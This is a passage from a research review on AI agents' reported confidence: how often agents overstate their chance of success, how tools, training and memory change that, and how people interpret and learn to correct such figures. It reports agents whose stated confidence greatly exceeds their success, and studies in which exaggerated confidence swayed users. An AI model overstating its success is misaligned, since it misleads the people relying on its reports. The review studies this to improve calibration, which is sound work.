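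Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models after every tool call to estimate their chance of success on 499 programming tasks from an easier collection, SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve.

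In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported that agents' confidence averaged 77% halfway through research tasks, although only 31% of runs succeeded. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. Discrimination between correct and wrong runs improved much more, with AUROC rising from at most 0.60 halfway to 0.85 at completion, though it was still below 0.70 when 90% of the work was done. Final confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run on correct runs and 6 points below it on wrong ones. Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction, since an agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is a poor guide to whether its final answer is correct. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through.

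Final confidence is useful in these tasks, but high confidence is only weak evidence of success. On average, more than half of the failed runs ended with a reported confidence of at least 80%. Rechecking every answer with confidence below 90% would catch about 76% of the failures, and about 88% of the rechecked answers would be wrong.

The agents in this study were far better at distinguishing success from failure at the end than the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. This is probably in part because the agents had done the work themselves and seen what their searches and commands returned, while the reviewers could only read the code. Programming alone doesn't explain the difference, because AUROC at the end of the command-line tasks was also 0.79 to 0.87.

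### How tools change confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues examined whether the kind of tool an agent uses affects its reported confidence in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (ACL, July 2026). They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a tool, and with a tool plus reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To compare confidence fairly, they averaged it over the questions that all three versions got wrong.

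| Questions and tool | No tool: accuracy / confidence when wrong | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% / 88% | 34.3% / 90% | 43.1% / 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% / 86% | 22.4% / 91% | 27.4% / 97% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% / 97% | 48.6% / 91% | 77.0% / 89% |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% / 97% | 5.8% / 90% | 19.8% / 88% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats completing a search as finding the answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Running code corrected only a small part of the overconfidence, since the trained model was still 88% or 89% confident when wrong.

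The comparison leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't show that search made calibration worse overall. On Natural Questions, the model without tools was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about 88% confident in all its answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent had a calibration error of 53 points. Search probably narrowed the overall gap by making the model right more often, while leaving the remaining errors harder to recognise.

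Xuan and colleagues then trained agents with a reward for both correctness and honest confidence. With q as the stated confidence, the reward is:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the agent can't gain by answering wrongly and reporting low confidence. Compared with ordinary search training, training with this reward cut calibration error by 23% to 68% across three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The largest cut was from 0.61 to 0.19, on questions unlike those used in training. Accuracy never fell by more than a point. AUROC also improved, by up to 17%, so the agents had learned to do more than lower their reported confidence.

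An alternative reward without that separation produced the best-calibrated agent, reducing the error on the same questions to 0.03, but accuracy fell from 35% to 21%.

The method also helped with mathematics, but on the hard AIME 2025 problems the error fell only from 0.69 to 0.52. These models are all much smaller than the leading ones, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the effects change with size.

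### Newer models and other tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, and rated their confidence after finishing. Calibration, or how closely confidence matched the actual success rate, was noticeably better in recent models, and Claude models were especially well calibrated. Discrimination, or how well confidence separated successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

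An agent's calibration can improve even if it gets no better at telling its successes from its failures. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.55 if it succeeds on 35% of tasks and 0.10 if it succeeds on 80%, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from success rates rising toward confidence that was already high. An agent that is well calibrated on one set of tasks may also be poorly calibrated on harder ones. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested here, overstated its success by 34 points in Kaddour and colleagues' review of finished code.

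Faulty answer keys can make agents look more overconfident than they are. In the τ-bench airline set, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors. Most agents' calibration scores improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, because agents were no longer marked wrong on tasks they had confidently solved.

Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, compared models' stated confidence with their correctness on medical, financial and general factual questions (MedQA, FinQA and TruthfulQA). GPT-OSS:20B, the larger of the two models they discuss, was consistently overconfident. Llama3:8B tended to be underconfident or varied by subject. TrustBench adjusts for this by fitting a separate curve for each model and subject to convert stated confidence into expected quality. The curves never convert higher stated confidence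 into lower expected quality.

This is weaker evidence than a count of successes. A small language model judged correctness, so its errors affect the results. The published comparison also averages confidence and correctness for each model and set of questions. These averages can show that a model is overconfident overall, but not whether the answers it gave with 90% confidence were correct more often than those it gave with 60%. Still, the comparison suggests that a user shouldn't apply the same correction to every agent's reported confidence, or even to one agent's confidence in every subject.

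### Whether experience raises confidence and success together

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1, and the model could decline any contract. It saw the result of each contract it accepted before considering the next. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. They used 512 different sequences.

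Every model still predicted more than 50% success on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half of the offers. For most models, discrimination improved only slightly. These agents could learn about their own limits but weren't getting better at programming, since the chance of success stayed at 50%. The instructions also told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which ordinary users may not do.

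*When Should Agents Remember?* (November 2026) found that long-term memory had mixed effects on agents' performance. After each task, an agent wrote a lesson for itself, and the researchers compared its performance with and without that lesson. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but caused failures on tasks just outside their proper scope. Errors could accumulate as the agent stored more lessons.

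Memory can also increase confidence without new evidence. Some systems compress conversations into stored facts, and *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that this can strip out expressions of doubt. A user's remark that a meeting has "probably" moved to Tuesday might be stored as a statement that it is on Tuesday. In all five models tested, a single wrong memory could lead to confident errors throughout later steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that an agent's stated confidence becomes more inflated as its working memory grows.

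Further training raised success more reliably, but its effect on confidence varied. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, training the search agent raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 34% to 43%, but also raised its confidence when wrong from 90% to 95%. Training the agent that ran code raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 49% to 77%, and its confidence when wrong fell slightly. A user therefore can't assume that a more accurate agent is also better at flagging its mistakes. None of these studies recorded an agent's confidence and success over weeks of use, so how the two change in a deployed assistant is still largely unknown.

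### From single steps to whole tasks

As the earlier coin-toss example showed, calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole task. The chance of completing a task also falls as the number of steps grows. If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 steps it is about 36%, and with 50 about 8%. To have a 95% chance of completing all ten steps, the agent would need to succeed at each one about 99.5% of the time.

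Small errors in confidence also compound over multiple steps. If an agent reports 95% confidence in each step but its true success rate is 90%, its chance of completing ten independent steps is 35% instead of the 60% implied by its reports.

Dependence between the steps would change these figures. If the failures always occur together, the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. If no two ever occur together, it succeeds only 50% of the time. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in two models doing simulated household tasks. Failures tended to cluster, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole sequence. Multiplying can also underestimate it when an agent notices a failed step and tries again.

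Other ways of combining the steps' confidence can overstate the chance that the whole task succeeds. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last step's confidence, the average across steps and the minimum as three separate measures for the whole task. For a task with nine steps at 99% and an early one at 20%, these give 99%, 91% and 20%. If the steps are independent, the true chance of success is 18%, so only the minimum comes close. But for ten independent steps at 95%, the minimum is 95% and the true chance is 60%.

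A more direct solution is to train the agent to predict the result of the whole task. Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B in October 2026. The model attempted each simulated household task several times, and Hathidara scored the confidence it stated at each step against the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not fall.

Hathidara also found that, in recordings from three environments, the step number and the length of the agent's output alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. These two measures matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the environments, presumably because longer runs are more likely to fail. But the trained agent could also identify, at its first step, many of the tasks it would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Such confidence could help a user decide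 which tasks to delegate, but it would give little warning that a particular attempt was going wrong.

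## Experiments on how people respond to stated confidence

An agent that reports 95% confidence but succeeds 75% of the time misleads its users only if they believe it. To test whether they do, researchers usually write a simulated AI's answers and confidence in advance, then let people follow or override the answers, such as which city a photograph shows. The AI doesn't learn or carry out actions, so most of these experiments cover only reported confidence, and a few leave out confidence too.

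### What a displayed figure can improve

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared a system that continuously updated its confidence with one that gave only its overall reliability. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, report that the updated figure improved trust calibration. People can use the updated figure, unlike a single overall one, to see which cases to worry about.

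Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that showing people an AI's confidence in each case improved trust calibration but didn't make joint decisions more accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that participants in that experiment were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. But if an AI's low-confidence answers are right 55% of the time, for example, sceptical people gain by overriding them only if they are right more often than that on the same questions. Questions that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too.

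Testing a proposed action can reveal an error even to a user who couldn't have done the task. Participants in the advice experiments couldn't test the advice, so the experiments may understate how useful accurate confidence would be to a user who can test actions.

In Fukuchi and Yamada's own experiment, seeing an AI's confidence helped people decide when to delegate to it. Participants had to read distorted text in 60 images, choosing for each whether to read it themselves or hand it to an AI that could read about half of them. When the program picked images at random for showing the AI's confidence, people chose worse as it showed confidence on fewer images. Omitting confidence figures did little harm if the program still showed them wherever a model predicted they would improve the person's choice.

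In an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada, participants kept relying too much on a system even though the screen always showed a reliability indicator. An additional alert reduced this over-reliance.

### Following an inflated figure

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its confidence averaged 60% in the first group, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs, participants rated their trust in the AI and said whether it was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then judged 30 more photographs. The researchers never revealed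 which answers were right.

Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Guessing among the three options would give 33%. Most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right.

Ten photographs are too few to reveal a 10-point gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, so participants' failure to notice it doesn't show carelessness. Even if the researchers had told them which answers were right, an AI with a true accuracy of 80% would get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Without that feedback, participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people working alone on these photographs were right 65% of the time.

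In a second experiment, the researchers helped another 126 people during practice by telling them which kind of AI they had, marking each answer and reporting the AI's overall accuracy at the end. In the table, misuse means adopting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

| AI's confidence | Help | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
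| Too low (60%) | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Accurate (70%) | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Too high (80%) | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too low (60%) | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Accurate (70%) | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Too high (80%) | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Without help, a 20-point difference in stated confidence went with a difference of about 30 points in adoption, although the AI was equally reliable. Yet the three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI's predictions, its confidence figures or its overall ability. People can trust two AIs and their confidence figures equally and still follow the one that claims 80% confidence far more often than the one that claims 60%.

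The people with the well-calibrated AI gained about 12 points, which would take them from 65% to about 77%, better than the AI alone. They evidently knew some things that the AI didn't, which may be why joint accuracy rose here. But every group saw some confidence figure, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the figure rather than the advice.

### Telling people that the figure is wrong

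With help, 74% of the people with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident one correctly identified which kind they had. Ten practice cases provide so little evidence of this that most of them were probably repeating what the researchers had told them.

The warning about overconfidence reduced misuse from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Average trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, so people had come to think less of the answers as well as subtracting 10 points from each confidence figure.

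Li and colleagues told the other group that their AI was more accurate than it claimed, and gave the example of an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and adoption didn't change significantly, even though participants had been given a good reason to follow its advice more often. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI's manner as they would a coworker's, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. People may also reason that an AI that misstates its own accuracy is probably wrong about other things.

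The help combined a statement, marked answers and an overall score, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered trust. The statement gave only the direction of the error, and the numbers in its example didn't match the AI in use. Li and colleagues didn't test a numerical correction, such as telling people that answers given with 80% confidence had so far been right 70% of the time. People could apply this to each case, and it might lower their opinion of the answers less.

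### High and low confidence on the same task

Li and colleagues showed each person one kind of AI, whereas Fregosi and colleagues (AAAI 2026) showed all 184 participants a mixture. Participants worked on 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

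On eight puzzles, the confidence label on the advice matched the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with matching labels and by 2 points after advice with reversed labels.

| Advice | Appropriate reliance | Harm from wrong advice | Rejection of right advice | Usefulness (1–4) |
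|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching label | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Backward label | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people used the advice well, for instance by switching to a right answer or resisting a wrong one. The next two columns are ratios, and higher values are worse in both. The first is how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. The second is how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice, divided by how often they accepted it. The last column is people's own rating of the advice.

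Backward labels attach high confidence to wrong advice and low confidence to right advice. The figures for harm from wrong advice are the same with backward labels as with high confidence, and the ratios for right advice are close to those with low confidence. The experiment therefore shows that people follow advice labeled confident and discount advice labeled hesitant, whether or not the label is deserved. The difference between 20 points and 2 could have arisen without people having any sense of the AI's calibration.

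Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches, since they rated advice with matching labels as slightly more useful. That difference was only 0.12 on a four-point scale. Ratings differed five times as much between high-confidence and low-confidence advice, so a slightly different mix of high and low labels in the two sets could also explain the 0.12 difference.

The label was accurate on eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, little better than chance, so someone who knew this would have ignored it. The exact size of the effects is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, and the accurate labels may have appeared on puzzles where advice was easier to use.

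By contrast, exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate in experiments by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), which Fregosi and colleagues also cite. This can happen when people would otherwise ignore too much good advice. Exaggeration is risky for an agent that people use for months, since they may come to discount it or fail to notice when it becomes harmful.

### Learning what the figures mean

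People can learn to correct an AI's stated confidence when they see whether its answers were right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

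The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, its confidence centred on about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. In the overconfident version, its confidence centred on about 88% when right and 50% when wrong, and in the underconfident version, on about 50% and 12%. In the reversed version, the AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

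Over 50 trials, people got better at judging whether an AI's answers were correct. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the share of correct judgements rose from 62% to 86% with the standard AI, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident one and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. People with the overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct. By the end they did so for only 19% and still recognised 92% of its right answers, so they had become selective rather than suspicious of everything.

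The reversed AI was much harder. Correct judgements rose from 42% to 69% on average, but 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in the other versions. The people who failed mostly ended up ignoring the confidence figure, while the others learned to read it backwards.

Few agents are less confident when they are right, but a similar failure could occur after an update. The new version might report lower confidence than the old one yet succeed more often. A user who expects higher confidence to mean better work would then trust the old version more.

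### The log-odds model of perceived accuracy

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two equations. The first converts the AI's stated confidence c into the accuracy v that a person perceives:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

The log-odds of c, log[c / (1 − c)], is 0 when c is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The number b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. The number w is the person's sensitivity to the confidence figure. If b = 0 and w = 1, the person takes every figure at face value, and if w = 0, the person ignores the figures.

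On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For a stated confidence of 90%, the log-odds are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, so

log[v / (1 − v)] = 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.12

and v is about 89%. A new user with these values takes "90%" almost literally. The same values turn a stated 50% into 65%, so a figure that ought to sound like a coin toss is treated as mildly reassuring. Perceived accuracy equals stated confidence only at about 87%. Below that people overrate the figure, and above it they discount it slightly. The average hides a great deal of variation, since the standard deviation of the starting w was 1.8.

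After each trial, the person compares the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the accuracy they expected. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and the two numbers change as follows:

- b becomes b + α_b × δ
- w becomes w + α_w × δ × log[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α_b and α_w set how much b and w change after each answer, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Suppose a new user sees the AI answer wrongly at a stated confidence of 90%. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The user will treat the next stated 90% as 82%.

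By the fiftieth trial with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. The next table uses w = 2.8. Its last column follows from the distributions Li and Steyvers used to generate the confidence figures.

| Stated confidence | Perceived accuracy at the start | Perceived accuracy after 50 trials | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | near 0% |
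| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | near 100% |

People learned that a stated confidence of 60% from this AI was a bad sign and that 90% was a very good one. Although the AI was overconfident overall, they trusted its 90% reports more at the end than at the start, because nearly all the overconfidence was in its lower figures. The values they learned were still much less extreme than the real ones, and they still trusted its 70% reports too much.

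Li and Steyvers inferred perceived accuracy in this model from how often people judged the AI correct at each level of confidence, rather than asking participants to report it. A person who believes that an AI is right 70% of the time, and so sensibly answers "correct" every time, would look the same in the model as someone who believes it is always right. The equation is therefore a better guide to when people accept an answer than to their exact beliefs. On average, it predicted 75% of their decisions.

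### What daily use leaves out

Learning was unusually easy in the dot experiment because the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (the distributions used imply an AUROC above 0.99). Someone who accepted every answer above about 75% confidence would have been right 97% of the time. The agents in the measurements described earlier had AUROCs from about 0.5 to 0.87, so no such rule would work as well for their users. Even a user who understands such an agent's confidence as well as possible will accept many failures and reject many successes.

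The experiment also told people the result immediately after each case. The update equations need g, but in daily use people often learn it late or never. People who accept an action without testing it may not find out that it was wrong. If they test only the low-confidence actions, they will learn what the agent's low figures mean but won't revise their view of its high figures. And if they treat the absence of complaints as success, an unnoticed error counts as g = 1 and raises their baseline trust in the agent.

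An agent's failures may also be rare. The simulated AI gave participants about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials, while an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would give two or three. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people completed only one short session, with immediate feedback and no chance to form their own judgement of the dots. The results show that people can learn to correct a confidence figure under good conditions, but not that most users do.

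### When the agent is learning too

The experiment also kept the relationship between confidence and accuracy fixed, so a stated 70% corresponded to the same accuracy in the first trial as in the fiftieth. With a learning agent, that relationship can change. None of these experiments tested a changing relationship, but Li and Steyvers' equations suggest what might happen.

The earlier agent reports 50% confidence in its first week and succeeds 50% of the time, then reports 95% in its fourth week and succeeds 75% of the time. If its user starts with the average values and sees every result, b can fall from 0.60 to 0 during the first week, so that the user reads "50%" correctly. But the log-odds of 50% are 0, so w never changes that week, and the user learns nothing about how to interpret a higher figure, however many results they see.

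When the agent starts reporting 95% confidence, the user still has w = 0.69. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, and 0.69 × 2.94 = 2.03, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 88%. A user whose trust was calibrated in the first week now overestimates the agent's accuracy by 13 points. A new user with b = 0.60 would perceive 93%, so the week of experience has helped only a little.

The error needn't last if the user keeps seeing every result. With the learning rates from the overconfident condition, a single failure at a stated 95% would lower perceived accuracy from 88% to 78%. But a success on the next try would raise it to 91%, so the user's trust would swing with the latest result instead of settling near 75%. People might well use smaller learning rates with an agent whose stated confidence is a poor predictor of its accuracy, but at any learning rate they have to see the failures to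 correct the error.

Improving an agent's calibration can also mislead an experienced user. Suppose someone has spent 50 trials with the overconfident AI, and the developer then replaces it with a perfectly calibrated one. By the values in the table, the user will undertrust a true 60%, reading it as 32%, and overtrust a true 90%, reading it as 99%. With the costs used earlier, where testing was worthwhile between 20% and 95%, the user would still test the 60% actions but would accept the 90% ones without a test. These errors would come from what the user learned about the old version, and they might not know that anything had changed.

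### Beliefs that change slowly

People also form a general opinion of how good an AI is, and that opinion seems to change more slowly than the evidence warrants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. It didn't learn, and it didn't show how confident it was. In each task's ten trials, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

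Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. A person's initial belief can be treated as a number of imagined earlier cases. If someone believes that an AI is right 60% of the time, and that belief has the weight of ten cases, it is as if they had seen six successes and four failures. A new failure makes that six out of 11, or about 55%. To find how much weight each participant's initial belief carried, the researchers asked them in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer.

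Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. The main estimate was 0.52 of the Bayesian step, and other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave 0.47 to 0.49. In the example, the person would go from 60% to about 57%. The benchmark depends on participants' own predictions, so the result means roughly that they changed their minds half as much as they had said they would.

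Users who adjust their beliefs too little after each result take longer to correct them. Suppose a user believes that an agent succeeds 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten cases, but its true success rate is 60%. If the agent succeeds in six of the next ten cases, the user's estimate should fall to 75% under Bayes' rule. A user who adjusts half as much would still estimate 82.5%.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points in a participant's belief at the end of one task went with a first estimate 3 to 4 points higher for the next. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task had no further effect once the analysis included the participant's belief about it. Biswas and colleagues consider this carryover irrational because beliefs should start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since an assistant that does well at one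 job may well be good at another, and a user with no other information can reasonably take that into account. Carrying beliefs over is still risky with an assistant that is right 90% of the time about pictures and 30% of the time about grammar.

People also let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were sure of themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites similar findings that people ask human advisers for less advice when they are confident in their own ability. A change in a user's self-confidence can therefore change how much work they give a learning agent.

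People's beliefs about an agent change slowly, which probably gives them only partial protection when its confidence rises too fast. In Li and Steyvers' equation, the stated figure c has its full effect on the first case in which it appears, while b and w change only after results come in. A user could hold the same general opinion of the agent in week four as in week one and still accept more of its actions, because the figure beside each one is now 95%. Biswas and colleagues didn't show confidence figures, so we can't tell from their experiment how a user's general opinion and the stated figure combine.

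### Confidence inferred from speed

People judge how confident an AI is even when it doesn't report its confidence. In six of the seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants rated the confidence of others they had watched making choices. In the first, 113 participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Neither reported any confidence, and the researchers generated the behaviour of both in the same way. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46.

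Participants also rated a choice as more confident when it came faster. This makes sense for people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. An AI's speed can depend on its hardware and on how much computation its developer allows, so a change of server could make an assistant seem more confident without improving it. Turvy, the simulated agent that learned to edit a bibliography, worked faster as its confidence grew, and these results suggest that its users would have understood the signal. However, the choices participants saw took seconds at most, and people may interpret speed differently when an agent works for an hour.

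The advantage for machines also appeared when the researchers called the robot a computer algorithm and when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. It disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face. A likely reason is that people expected machines to be good at images and facts but had no such expectation about emotions.

Colombatto and Fleming tested this explanation directly. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both right 65% of the time and asked participants how confident each one seemed. The algorithm with the better record was rated 59 and the other 55. The difference is small, but it shows that a better record can make identical behaviour look more confident.

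This creates a possible loop for an agent that learns. Early success leads people to expect more of the agent, so they see its later choices as more confident, which may raise their trust again. The experiments support parts of this loop. In most of them, people who attributed more confidence to an agent also tended to rate it as more trustworthy, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.4, but these correlations don't show which came first. In another experiment, participants changed their answers more often when advice came from an algorithm than when it came from an equally accurate person. People attributed less excess confidence to the machines as they watched more choices, so experience seems to weaken the first impression.

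### Confidence inferred from wording and length

Language models usually explain their answers, which gives people more to interpret. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers had computed a confidence figure from the probabilities inside each model, but participants never saw it.

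These internal confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. Part of that overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them across the whole range of model confidence, which probably included more hard questions than people meet in ordinary use. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on what they expect the models' average accuracy to be.

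Most participants had little knowledge of their own to add. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models give a long explanation, a short one or none. Each response opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were much more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident with none. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

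This experiment is the closest evidence here on fluency, the ease and polish of a model's writing, but it varied the length of the text and not how well it read. If the effect extends to agents, one that learns to write longer explanations may gain trust without becoming more reliable. Asking for more explanation may then be a poor way to check an action, at least for a user who can't judge the explanation's content.

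Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model matched its wording to its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two agreed, such as a low-confidence answer that began with "I am not sure". In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. No participant worked with a model that consistently worded its answers this way, so nobody could learn to rely on its phrases. The method also can't help with errors made with high internal confidence, because the model would introduce them with the same "I am sure" as its correct answers.

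## Experiments in which people teach an agent and watch it improve

In the experiments described so far, the AI's ability stayed the same while people learned about it. In this section's experiments, people teach an agent, and its ability changes or appears to change. Some of the agents really learned from their teachers. Others followed a script that made them seem to learn, which let the researchers show everyone the same pattern of successes and failures. Most of the agents didn't report confidence. The section ends with the two experiments in which they did.

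### Teachers, supervisors and early mistakes

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, had people train a virtual robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They randomly assigned each participant to be either an interactive teacher or a supervisor. The robot's learning was scripted so that it went from making many mistakes to making almost none over 15 trials. Participants reported their trust during the training. The researchers studied how people took part and did not test reported confidence.

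Teachers lost less trust in the robot after its early mistakes than supervisors did. They also trusted it more to do well on additional tasks and took more of the credit for its improvement. These results held even when the robot learned slowly.

The teachers lost less trust than the supervisors, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had better judgement. The robot was unreliable at first, so supervisors whose trust fell sharply may have judged it more accurately at that point. The teachers' patience turned out to be justified because the script made the robot improve. If the robot had kept making mistakes, the same patience would have been overtrust.

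An earlier experiment by the same two researchers tracked trust through 15 trials in which 220 people taught a simulated robot. According to the summary in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), trust could strengthen over time when people took part in the teaching, although the robot's behaviour was pre-programmed.

How much people trust a learning agent may also affect how they teach it. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) found that people chose whether to tell a robot what to do or evaluate what it had done based on its recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it.

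### When giving feedback lowers trust

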